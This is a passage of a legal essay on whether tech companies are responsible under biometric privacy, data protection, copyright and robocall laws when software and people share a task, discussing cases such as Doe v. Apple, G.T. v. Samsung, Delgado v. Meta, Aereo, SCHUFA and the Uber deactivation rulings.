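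On September 30, 2026, the judge declined to rule for either side on whether the templates can identify a person. That is now a question of fact, as is whether the templates are scans of face geometry at all, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026).

But an Apple ID names the phone's owner, not her aunt. The group the plaintiffs want to represent has changed in a way that fits this. In 2020 it was every Illinois citizen whose face appeared in photos on their own Apple device or somebody else's. According to 9to5Mac, the broadest of the later classes covers citizens whose own device put a picture of them into a People album, whether or not it was tagged with a name. The aunt may therefore have a claim because of her own iPhone, but not because of her niece's. Her niece's phone scans her face just as thoroughly, but Apple is much less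 likely to know who she is there.

In *Delgado v. Meta*, the argument was about voices rather than faces. An Illinois woman who had used the audio functions of Facebook and Messenger accused Meta of collecting her voiceprint, a record of vocal characteristics that can distinguish one speaker from another. Meta replied that it had only "mere voice recordings" and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in a May 2026 decision that became public in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026).

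Illston's test was whether Meta could have identified the speaker. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes her as writing that "BIPA applies if it could", a phrase she took from *Zellmer*. The same standard had protected Meta from a stranger's claim, but this plaintiff was a user, so the case continued. The plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and that it had systems for matching people by probability. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a user formally submits a voice sample under their name. Amazon had argued similarly in a case about its Alexa assistant that a speaker who had never enrolled in its Voice ID feature was a "total stranger" to it. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* reports that the court denied Amazon's motion to dismiss.

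*Delgado* and the 2024 Samsung ruling apply much the same test, which is whether the company could work out who the person is, including from other information it has. They came out differently because Samsung's users had not alleged any such information, while Meta's user in *Delgado* had found some. The main split is between these two rulings and *Konow* and *Brown*, whose tests don't involve identity at all.

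Meta objected that the test goes too far when it asked permission for an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), it questioned whether a recording should count as a voiceprint simply because the company has the technology to convert it into another kind of data that could identify the speaker when combined with further data. Illston refused permission in July, reasoning that *Zellmer* had already supplied the standard, MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports.

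Any company with a photograph and face recognition software could make a face template, but the Act expressly excludes photographs, so the ability to convert them is not enough. The Act has no matching exclusion for voice recordings. If the ability to convert is enough for them, an ordinary archive of voicemails could count as a store of voiceprints. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. One sensible limit would be to count only the systems a company already runs, not everything its engineers could build. The evidence she relied on would probably meet that limit.

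### The European test of identifiability

European law expressly requires courts to consider other information that could help identify someone, whereas American judges have had to interpret the word "identifier" to include it. The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a court considers all the means that the company *or another person* is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking account of cost, time and the available technology.

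The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the main principle in *Breyer* (2016), under the law that preceded the GDPR. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' internet addresses. The addresses were dynamic (they could change with each connection), and the government could not tell from an address alone who had visited, but the visitor's internet provider could. The court held that the addresses were personal data in the government's hands if it had legal means of getting the provider's information and was reasonably likely to use them. The addresses would not be personal data if the law prohibited identifying the visitor, or if doing so would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant.

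*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned the duties of an organisation that sent coded data to another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key to the codes. The Court of Justice held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it could reasonably identify the people who wrote the comments. But the SRB, which could identify them, had to judge its duty to tell those people who would receive their data from its own position when it collected the comments.

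The two halves of a split system can therefore have different legal status. A firm that receives unnamed face templates and has no realistic way to get the names may be outside the GDPR, while the firm that kept the names is still bound by it after sending the templates elsewhere. Under *Breyer*, however, the first firm can probably identify people if it can lawfully and easily ask its partner who they are, even if it has never asked. The American rulings depend mainly on what the defendant itself holds, so two cooperating companies have more to gain from keeping names and faces apart in Illinois than in Europe.

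Under the GDPR, too, data can identify someone without naming them. The recitals mention "singling out" a person as one way of identifying them, and a camera system that recognises the same unnamed visitor every week arguably does that. The Samsung users would have had a better argument in Europe, at least on this point. But the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data apply only when the purpose of the processing is to identify someone uniquely, so software that maps a face for another purpose may be subject only to the ordinary rules. Illinois has one set of duties for everything, so more depends on a single definition.

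These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else can. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt the new definition. How a system is judged under the GDPR may therefore depend on which wording applied at the time.

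### Unnamed groups and harmless scans

The two main readings of BIPA differ on whether the data in some ordinary products count as biometric identifiers. The table covers only that question. A company has duties under BIPA only if it also possesses or collects the identifiers.

| Product | Every scan of face geometry counts | A scan counts only if the company could identify the person |
|---|---|---|
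| A make-up app maps a face to draw lipstick on it, then deletes the map | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| A photo app groups unnamed faces on the user's phone | Counts | Doesn't count, on the Samsung reasoning |
| The same app sends the faces and the user's labels to a company that can read both | Counts | Probably counts |
| A shop recognises returning visitors but has no names for them | Counts | Doubtful |
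| A shop takes customers' names before scanning them | Counts | Counts |

The first reading is easy to apply, because an inspector only needs to know whether the software scanned a face. Its drawback is that it covers the make-up app. The app's maker could ask the user for consent on the opening screen, but it would also need a release from the friend who leans into the picture. Without one, it could owe her at least $1,000 for a map of her face that lasted a second and never left the phone, though it is hard to see what she has lost.

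Still, the first reading requires a scan of face *geometry*. In September, Rosenstengel threw out the claims against Apple that rested only on cropped pictures of faces. According to her order, as quoted by Rijo, the software that makes the crops finds faces and their landmarks but "does not map the coordinates of the face". A camera that only draws a box around each face, to focus or count heads, has a good defence on either reading.

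The second reading exempts the make-up app, but it may also exempt the shop. Suppose the shop has templates of a thousand regulars and two years of records showing when each one came in, what she bought and who was with her. It has no names, so on the Samsung reasoning it may not need anyone's consent. Then it starts a loyalty scheme, and customers give their names at the till in view of the camera. By matching their faces to the templates, the shop can attach names to two years of visits in one afternoon.

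BIPA handles that badly if coverage depends only on whether a scan can identify someone, because the Act requires consent *before* a company collects an identifier. If a court judges the scans as they were when the shop made them, the shop never needed consent for its two years of records. If the court judges them after the scheme began, the shop broke a duty that it didn't have at the time. The second result is harsh on the shop, but the first would reward any company that collects the faces first and the names later. Jenkins was right that a face scan is of little use while nobody can tell whose it is, but people keep the same face for decades, so a company that finds the name once can keep identifying the person.

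The second reading has more support from appeal courts than the first and fits the word "identifier" better. It is tolerable only if courts count the names a company can readily get as well as those it has, and reconsider whether the output identifies anyone when the company gains new names. Otherwise it protects a split system in which software does all the tracking and a person adds a name at the end.

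It also makes coverage depend on facts that outsiders can't see. Samsung's users lost before they could demand any documents. Zellmer got further, but had little evidence to counter one product manager's account of how the software worked. The claim in *Delgado* survived because the plaintiff had evidence about Meta's account links and matching systems. A regulator or auditor with the power to inspect a company doesn't have to rely on the company's description of its own abilities. They can pick an unlabelled template, give it to the company's engineers along with everything else the company holds, and see whether the engineers can name the person.

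## Deciding whether the toolmaker or the user performed the step

Even if the engineers can name the person, so that the template counts as a biometric identifier on either reading, the company has no duties under BIPA unless it possessed or collected the template. The company wrote the photo app that scans the aunt's picture, and the niece owns the phone it runs on, but neither gave an order to measure the aunt's face. A court has to decide whether the measurement was the company's act or the niece's.

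American judges have faced this problem in biometric privacy and in copyright. In recent privacy cases they have asked who controls the data the machine produced, while in copyright cases they have mostly asked who pressed the button.

### Control of the data in the Samsung case

On August 7, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit over Samsung's Gallery app. BIPA doesn't define "possession", "collect", "capture" or "obtain", so Judge Lee took their ordinary meaning from earlier Illinois decisions. His opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, cites *People v. Ward*, where the Illinois Supreme Court said that people possess a thing when they have or take control of it, or hold it at their disposal. For the three verbs, he relied on the statement in *Cothron*, the White Castle case, that they "all mean to gain control". A company therefore has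 no duties under Section 15(a) or 15(b) unless it has some control over the biometric data.

The users mostly alleged that Samsung controlled the software. They said that Samsung decided whether the app made templates and how the phone stored them, and that users only licensed the software and could neither alter it nor turn off the face scanning. Lee thought that none of this showed that Samsung controlled the templates themselves. The complaint did not allege that the templates had left the phones, that Samsung could access, modify or use them, or that it forced anyone to photograph faces.

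He compared the app to a camera lucida, a drawing aid whose prism makes a scene appear on the paper so that an artist can trace it. An artist who draws portraits this way and keeps them in a portfolio has captured her sitters' faces. The company that sold her the prism has no control over the portfolio, and she could have used the prism only to draw fruit and flowers.

Lee admitted that the example might stretch BIPA beyond its limits. It does show that selling a tool doesn't give the seller whatever the customer makes with it. But an artist decides to draw each portrait and draws it herself, whereas a Gallery user decides only to take a picture, and the app then measures every face in it whether she wants that or not. A closer comparison would be a prism that automatically measured each sitter and locked the figures in a compartment the artist couldn't open. The compartment would still be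 in her studio, and the manufacturer couldn't read the figures. This comparison still supports Lee's conclusion, but his remark that users take pictures "voluntarily" does little to support it.

The court only assumed that BIPA covers the templates, so its ruling is about who has them. The ruling would not help Samsung much if the company started copying the templates to its own servers.

The users suspected that Samsung had done so already. Until September 2021 they could back up their Gallery photos to Samsung's cloud, and they argued that the backups probably included the templates. They also cited the statement in Samsung's privacy policy that the company "may collect" biometrics. Lee found both points too speculative. He acknowledged that Samsung knows far more about its software than its customers do, but replied that customers can learn a good deal from patents and other public documents.

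That standard is demanding because a patent describes what a company might build, and a user can't tell from it what her phone actually sends.

### Earlier rulings on phones and computers

Lee relied on two earlier decisions. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court considered Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock a device with its owner's fingerprint or face. The users argued that because Apple's software collected their data, Apple did too. The court replied that this argument "equates the product with the company", and that the user employs the device and its software as tools to "capture her own biometric information". Users could also disable the features and delete the data, and nobody alleged that Apple kept a copy on its servers.

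In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), a federal trial court in northern Illinois dismissed a claim about face-scanning software in Windows. The plaintiff argued that Microsoft controlled people's ability to use the software. The court answered that this "is not the same as control of the facial scan data", and that the plaintiff had confused "providing the tool versus using the tool".

Judge Rosenstengel had taken the opposite view in *Hazlitt v. Apple* in June 2021. Apple argued that its users "own and control the devices" that scan the faces, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle*. The users alleged that Photos stored face templates in databases on the device that only Apple could access. They also said they could not delete the templates or turn the feature off, and had to accept it to use the device. Rosenstengel held that this was enough to allege "complete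 and exclusive control" by Apple, and that Apple would possess the data if the allegations were true. She did not decide whether they were true.

Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) presents these decisions as two competing lines of cases, and Lee as choosing *Barnett* and *Bhavilai* over *Hazlitt*. On the facts, the choice was closer than his opinion suggests. Barnett could turn off Face ID, but Samsung's users said they could not turn off face scanning, which makes them more like the users in *Hazlitt*. Lee could have distinguished *Hazlitt* because its users had alleged that Apple could access the templates, but he went further and said the other cases fit the Act's words better.

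Whether a missing off switch should matter depends on what "collecting" means. If it means gaining control of data, the switch hardly matters, because it doesn't affect who ends up with the template. If it means performing an act, the switch matters a lot, because it is hard to say that a user who can't prevent a scan is the one performing it. Lee used the first meaning. Mayer Brown still advises companies to let users disable the feature and delete the data, which is sensible because the Illinois Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the point.

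Barnett scanned his own face, but the niece's phone scans her aunt's, which raises a difficulty that didn't arise in *Barnett*. If the tool's user captures the data, the niece has captured her aunt's. BIPA's duties fall on any "private entity", defined to include individuals, so on a strict reading the niece should have published a retention policy and obtained a signed release before photographing her aunt at Christmas. Nobody seems to want that result, so in practice calling the user the collector leaves the aunt with nobody to hold responsible.

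That may be tolerable as long as the template stays on the phone. Illinois passed BIPA after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and left its customers wondering who would get their prints. Samsung can't sell or leak a template it has never had. The aunt can still object that somebody measured her face without asking, but a law about what companies do with biometric data is a weak basis for that complaint.

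### Apple's servers

*Hazlitt* is still being litigated, now as *Doe v. Apple*. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that Rosenstengel certified it as a class action on June 5, 2026. She approved one class and two subclasses, according to Mealey's *1 Class, 2 Subclasses Certified In Apple Biometric Data Class Action Case* (2026). The definitions below come from 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition*, and the estimated sizes come from Cult of Mac's *Apple Photos lawsuit over facial recognition data can move forward*. The last two columns multiply each size by BIPA's damages for negligent violations and for intentional or reckless ones.

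| Group | Illinois citizens who belong to it | Estimated size | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local device class | Their own Apple device put a photo of them into a People album at any time since September 13, 2016 | 6.5 million | $6.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| iCloud subclass | They had a device with a People album *tagged with their name or another identifier*, and used iCloud to store photos, in the same period | 1 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
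| iCloud faceprint subclass | Their device ran iOS 17.6 or similarly recent software and put a photo of them into a People album, and they had at least 10 gigabytes of iCloud storage and 5,000 photos and videos there, at any time since March 25, 2025 | 2.6 million | $2.6 billion | $13 billion |

Cult of Mac describes the smaller groups as additions to the largest, but the definitions overlap heavily, so adding up the rows would count many people twice. The ceiling for the whole case is therefore still $32.5 billion.

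The iCloud subclass, the only one that depends on somebody having typed a name, has probably dropped out of the case. Rijo reports that when Rosenstengel threw out the claims about cropped pictures, she also removed the group that relied on them. AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) calls that group a subclass, and the other subclass is about faceprints, the parties' term for Apple's face templates. If that inference is right, people whose pictures had names attached have lost, while people with unlabelled templates can continue. A cropped photo with a caption isn't a scan of face geometry, though this would still be a strange result under a law against naming people.

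Both sides asked Rosenstengel to decide the rest of the case without a trial, and she refused both. Apple does not dispute that it had no written retention policy for face recognition in Photos and obtained no written consent from Illinois users. So if a jury finds that the templates are biometric data and that Apple controlled them, Apple will have little basis for arguing that it complied.

Rosenstengel left open, as a question of fact, whether Apple controls templates that stay on users' devices. This part of the case survived *G.T. v. Samsung*, even though the Seventh Circuit's rulings bind her. Lee was judging a complaint that, in his view, alleged nothing about Samsung's access to the data, whereas Apple's users have had years to gather evidence about what Apple can do with their data. They will still have to show that Apple controls the templates, and evidence that it controls the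 Photos app won't be enough.

The claims about templates on Apple's servers are separate from those about templates on users' devices. Samsung's users only guessed that face data had left their phones, but Rosenstengel wrote in her certification order that Apple's users had evidence that the company collected faceprints and "automatically uploaded them to the iCloud Photo Library", according to Cities 92.9. In Lee's comparison, this would be like the prism company keeping a copy of the portfolio in its own warehouse. If the on-device claims fail and the server claims succeed, the case shrinks from 6.5 million people to about 2.6 million, and the most Apple could owe falls to $13 billion.

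Apple responded at an August 27 hearing that the data are fully encrypted once they leave a user's device (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*). With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices hold the keys, so Apple says it can't read the templates it stores. Rosenstengel rejected this argument a month later. According to Rijo, she considered Apple's ability to lock, move or delete the data enough to establish control.

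Rosenstengel has a good argument under *Ward*, since a company that can delete something at will arguably holds it at its disposal. A warehouse possesses the locked trunks it stores, but it is less clear whether it also possesses the letters inside them. Lee found that the Samsung complaint didn't show that the company could "access, modify, or use" the data, and Apple can't use a template it can't read. An appeals court might well find that Rosenstengel set the bar too low.

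Encryption may help Apple more on the open question of whether it can identify anyone from the templates than on control. A company can control a file, for example by deleting it, without being able to tell whose face is in it. If the trial court decides that liability requires Apple to be able to identify people from the templates, Apple could lose on control and still win, because it can't identify anyone from them while they are encrypted.

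Data stored on a device may not stay there after a software update. After *Barnett*, Biometric Update's *Apple wins US biometric privacy case on appeal* noted an outside chance that updates could give Apple some control, a question the court hadn't decided. The question is more serious now because, as Cult of Mac reports, the plaintiffs claim that Apple has started storing some users' faceprints on its own servers. The subclass for those users begins with a particular version of the software. If the claim is right, Apple changed where the data went by changing the program. That doesn't mean Apple controlled every template beforehand, because being able to take data is different from having it. But an auditor who finds that all templates stay on the phone has checked only one version of the app, and should check again after the next update.

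Holland (2026) reports in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* that by late October 2026 the case was heading for a trial or a settlement. Nobody has yet established that Apple broke the law.

### Copyright law and the person who presses the button

In 2006 Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, announced a video recorder that would run on its own computers rather than on a box in the customer's home. When a customer pressed "record", the computers would save the programme to hard disk space reserved for her. Film studios and television networks sued. They claimed only that Cablevision itself copied and performed their programmes, not that it helped customers infringe copyright, which is a separate kind of liability.

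In *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for Cablevision, holding that its customers made the recordings stored on its machines. The person who presses the button on an ordinary video recorder makes the recording, and the court saw no reason to treat Cablevision's customers differently just because the machine was on the company's premises. Similarly, a shop that lets customers use its photocopier doesn't make their copies. The judges contrasted this with a customer who asks an employee for a copy, in which case the shop makes the copy because its employee chooses to operate the machine.

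Adding a person may not always move responsibility away from the company. Under *Cablevision*, a company that puts one of its own staff between the request and the result may be more directly responsible than one that automates everything. Cablevision benefited because the customer decided to record.

The court also held that Cablevision did not perform the programmes "to the public" when it played a recording back, because each transmission went to one customer from her own copy. The start-up Aereo built its service around that holding. From 2012 its customers could watch broadcast television over the internet almost live. When a customer chose a programme, Aereo's system assigned her one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse, saved a separate copy for her, and began streaming it a few seconds later. Each customer had her own antenna and copy even when thousands were watching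 the same programme.

The Second Circuit accepted this argument in 2013. Judge Denny Chin, who had ruled against Cablevision as a trial judge, dissented and called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" designed to exploit a perceived loophole. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014).

Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment and that its customers performed the programmes, since nothing happened until they clicked. Justice Breyer relied mainly on history in rejecting this. Early cable companies had put up large antennas and relayed broadcasts to homes by wire. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that they did not perform the programmes, because they were only improving their viewers' reception. Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976, partly to overturn those decisions. Breyer thought Aereo was doing nearly the same thing as the cable companies Congress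 meant to cover. Their signals flowed constantly, while Aereo's system sent a programme only after a customer clicked, but he thought this difference was too small to change the result. Making a separate copy for each customer didn't change it either, because a company can perform to the public by sending the same programme to many people one at a time.

Aereo lost, even though its customers started every transmission, because Congress had already rejected the idea that a company relaying broadcasts was just a supplier of equipment. Justice Breyer accepted that a user's part in operating equipment and choosing content might matter for other kinds of service, and he declined to decide about remote recorders like Cablevision's.

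Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have kept the rule that whoever presses the button performs the act. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He thought Aereo might still be liable for helping its customers infringe, and that it was up to Congress to close any loophole in the law. He also objected that the majority didn't explain how closely a service must resemble cable television to be liable. That is a fair criticism, and lower courts have mostly dealt with it by reading *Aereo* narrowly. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), for example, the Ninth Circuit still required some act by the company that directly caused the copying.

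Using *Aereo* against Samsung would require evidence that the Illinois legislature considered software running on a customer's own device and decided to cover it. The bankruptcy of Pay By Touch suggests otherwise, since its customers were worried about a database that the company held.

*Cablevision* doesn't apply neatly here either. Cablevision's customers pressed "record" every time, but the recordings were on the company's disks, where it could presumably move or delete them. If BIPA had applied to those recordings, Cablevision would have controlled them under Rosenstengel's test. Samsung's users never pressed a button to make a face template, yet Samsung won because the users couldn't show that it controlled the templates. A company that defends itself by saying the customer pressed the button therefore needs to check whether the rule restricts making something or having it.

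## Deciding whether the human step is real

Cablevision's customers chose what to record, so it mattered that they pressed the button. A company can also hire people to press a button without giving them any choice to make. American debt collectors did this to place telephone calls, and for several years judges accepted it.

### The clicker agents

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids companies from calling a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person has agreed to such calls. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. That definition doesn't mention people, but in 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues rules under the Act, described an autodialer's basic function as dialling numbers without human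 intervention. Many courts used that description as their test.

LiveVox, a call-centre software company, offered a dialer called the Human Call Initiator that put a person into every call. A debt collector uploaded a list of mobile numbers, and the software chose one and showed it to a "clicker agent", who clicked a box on the screen to launch the call. If somebody answered, a second worker, the "closer agent", spoke to them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a clicker could launch a call only when a closer was free.

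Between January and October 2015, the National Student Loan Program, a non-profit that guarantees student loans, used this system to call Maurice Collins 206 times about his overdue payments. He had told the callers at least once to stop. He sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, and in *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018) he argued that the clickers provided no "meaningful" intervention because they could not choose which number to call. They clicked through the list from bottom to top and had no button for declining or skipping a call.

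Judge Renée Bumb conceded that the level of human intervention "may seem minimal". She still ruled against Collins because the software could not start a call until somebody clicked, and because every court that had examined the question had reached the same result. She cited seven earlier rulings, from states including Massachusetts and Nevada.

Judge Kevin McNulty of the same court had written one of the seven, *Fleming v. Associated Credit Services, Inc* (2018), without much enthusiasm. Diana Fleming had fallen behind on her electricity bills, and a collection agency called her about sixteen times. She pointed out that a clicker who didn't want to place a call could only log out and stop working. "Factually, she has a point," McNulty wrote. He accepted that the arrangement might harass people much as robocalls do. But the Act regulated equipment, and a person started each call. He wrote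 that the agency had found "an effective workaround" that Congress could ban but had not.

McNulty was right about the purpose of the click. If the agency had replaced its clickers with a timer, the same phones would have rung in the same order. The best defence of the clickers is that they slowed the calls down. Each call took a moment of paid time, which put some limit on how many people the agency could reach in a day. But it didn't limit how often the agency called the same person, which was what Collins and Fleming complained about.

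A Michigan case shows how much depended on the click. Stellar Recovery used both the clicker system and another dialer to call Lakisha Smith about a debt. According to Manatt's *Defendant’s Calling System Ruled Not an Autodialer*, the company conceded that the other dialer was an autodialer because it involved no clickers, but won on the calls that a clicker had launched. After Stellar won a similar case in Florida, Morrison Foerster advised companies worried about the Act to choose calling systems that can't work without a person.

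Collins also argued that the clicker dialer was one mode of a larger LiveVox product that could dial by itself. Bumb disagreed, because the two dialers ran on separate servers with separate software, and because the legal test was what equipment could do at present. There was a good reason for that limit. In 2015 the FCC had tried to count what equipment could do after changes to its software, and a federal appeals court struck this down in 2018, partly because it seemed to make every smartphone an autodialer.

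Anyone judging a split system has to draw the same boundary around what counts as the system. LiveVox's clicker dialer involves a person in every call, but the LiveVox platform as a whole does so only when the client chooses that dialer.

The clickers protected collectors only from a rule about automation. Fleming had also sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which forbids debt collectors from repeatedly ringing someone's phone to annoy them. That ban applies whether a person or a machine dials the number, and McNulty let the claim go ahead.

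### The Supreme Court's narrower definition

*Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) made the clickers largely unnecessary. Noah Duguid had kept receiving texts from Facebook about logins to an account he had never opened. The Ninth Circuit allowed his claim because it read the law as requiring only that an autodialer store numbers and dial them automatically. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the equipment must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers.

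The Court relied mainly on grammar, but it also considered what Congress was worried about in 1991, which was that machines dialling random numbers could reach emergency lines and machines dialling in sequence could tie up every line at a business. Duguid's reading would have covered almost any modern mobile phone. He warned that the ban would have little to apply to as number generators went out of use. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the Act to keep up with technology. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, also calls number generators obsolescent.

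A debt collector works from a list of people who owe money, so it doesn't need random numbers. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Duguid*, it can usually let a computer dial the whole list without the system counting as an autodialer. Clicking to dial "doesn't really matter anymore", according to the trade blog TCPAWorld's *NINTH CIRCUIT REJECTS FN7!* (2022). For years, companies had paid people to click as protection against a reading of the Act that the Court rejected in *Duguid*.

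In January 2022, the Ninth Circuit considered the LiveVox system in *Meier v. Allied Interstate LLC*. Richard Meier argued that the system met even the new definition, because it stored a client's numbers and dialled them in sequence, following the order of the list. The judges answered that this would make nearly every system with a stored list an autodialer, a result the Supreme Court had just rejected. They added that Meier would have lost anyway, since the clicker dialer "cannot function without a human agent clicking on phone numbers". Switching to the automated dialer was not simple, since it took at least five steps.

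*Meier* would be weak support for a company arguing that one click takes its own split system outside a rule about automation. The judges gave the click as their second reason, after one that already settled the case, and they marked the decision as non-precedential.

### Credit scores and the bank's decision

European judges have given more weight to how far the machine's output determines the decision than to who acts last. Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and then only with safeguards.

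The main case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

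In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a loan. The court reached this conclusion even though software had produced the score and a bank had refused the loan, which is about as strong a defence as a company in a split system could have.

The court reached this result by applying the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. As for the effect on the person, the score played a "determining role", since the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

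This reasoning makes it unnecessary to ask whether the bank clerk's part was real. If the score counts as the decision, the clerk acts only after the decision is made, and no person took part in calculating the score. The clerk's behaviour still matters as evidence, because a bank that often lends to people with poor scores is not drawing strongly on those scores.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have decided nothing and would not owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it to her but could not give it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. OQ would then not find out why she couldn't borrow money. The court called this a risk of circumventing Article 22. That is a strong reason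 for its reading, and it applies whether or not SCHUFA meant to avoid accountability.

The judgment has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, finds it unclear whether a score is a decision at all, and points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The judges gave no figure for "strongly", so a lender that follows the score seven times in ten would be a hard case. Some newer laws use similar thresholds, such as whether software "substantially replaces" human judgement. The ruling also does not ban credit scores, since a company can still rely on one of the exceptions.

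The *SCHUFA* ruling could matter for face recognition in shops. Suppose a software firm alerts guards whenever a camera matches a customer to a list of banned people, and the guards turn away nearly everyone flagged. The firm can say that the guards decide, but after *SCHUFA* the alert itself may be the decision if being turned away affects the customer seriously enough. A regulator could learn much about whether the guards really decide by counting the alerts and the flagged people the guards let in.

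### Uber's review team in Kraków

Eight months before *SCHUFA*, a Dutch appeal court had to decide whether human reviewers at Uber had any real role in deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had told the lower court that software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

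On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers. (One of its barristers, Jacob Turner, advised the drivers' lawyer.) The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers had a right to an explanation.

The appeal judges had heard much the same account of the team but wanted evidence for it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), the reviewers worked in Kraków, and nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then based its decision on the conversation. Requiring a second person to agree adds little protection if both people look at the same fraud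 signal and neither phones the driver.

The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that one of the four drivers' claims failed for lack of evidence. In the linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, WageIndicator records that the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", among other things. The court treated calculating that score as an automated decision, which partly anticipated the later ruling in *SCHUFA*.

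Both companies had argued that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court thought that withholding everything was disproportionate when drivers were losing their work, and it granted most of the information requests. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a judge found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, for failing to give two drivers the explanation they were due (WageIndicator, *October 2023*, 2023).

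The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over other deactivations. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or removed them for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, a summary by the French regulator CNIL. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022 and reports Uber's reply that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. That dispute is about whether anyone reviewed the cases at all, which should be easier to establish from records than whether a review was real.

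In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would have rewritten Article 22. They are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then removed the change from a draft compromise, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus*. By June 2026 negotiators had a provisional deal on the package's AI rules, but the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). So a company would be unwise to plan on a weaker Article 22.

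### How well people check a machine's face matches

Uber's reviewers could have phoned a driver, but someone checking a face match often has only two photographs to compare. Experiments give a fair idea of how accurately people do this.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examines a system for catching passport fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photos and listed the faces most like an applicant's, and a person had to decide whether any of them showed the applicant. Student volunteers got more than half of these decisions wrong for adults and more than 60% wrong for children. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than the students. Specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points.

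The task is hard because the software picks the closest faces from a very large number of people, so even the wrong answers look like the applicant. A person who is good at telling random strangers apart may be poor at telling one man from his eight nearest lookalikes. The task gets harder as the software gets better at finding similar faces.

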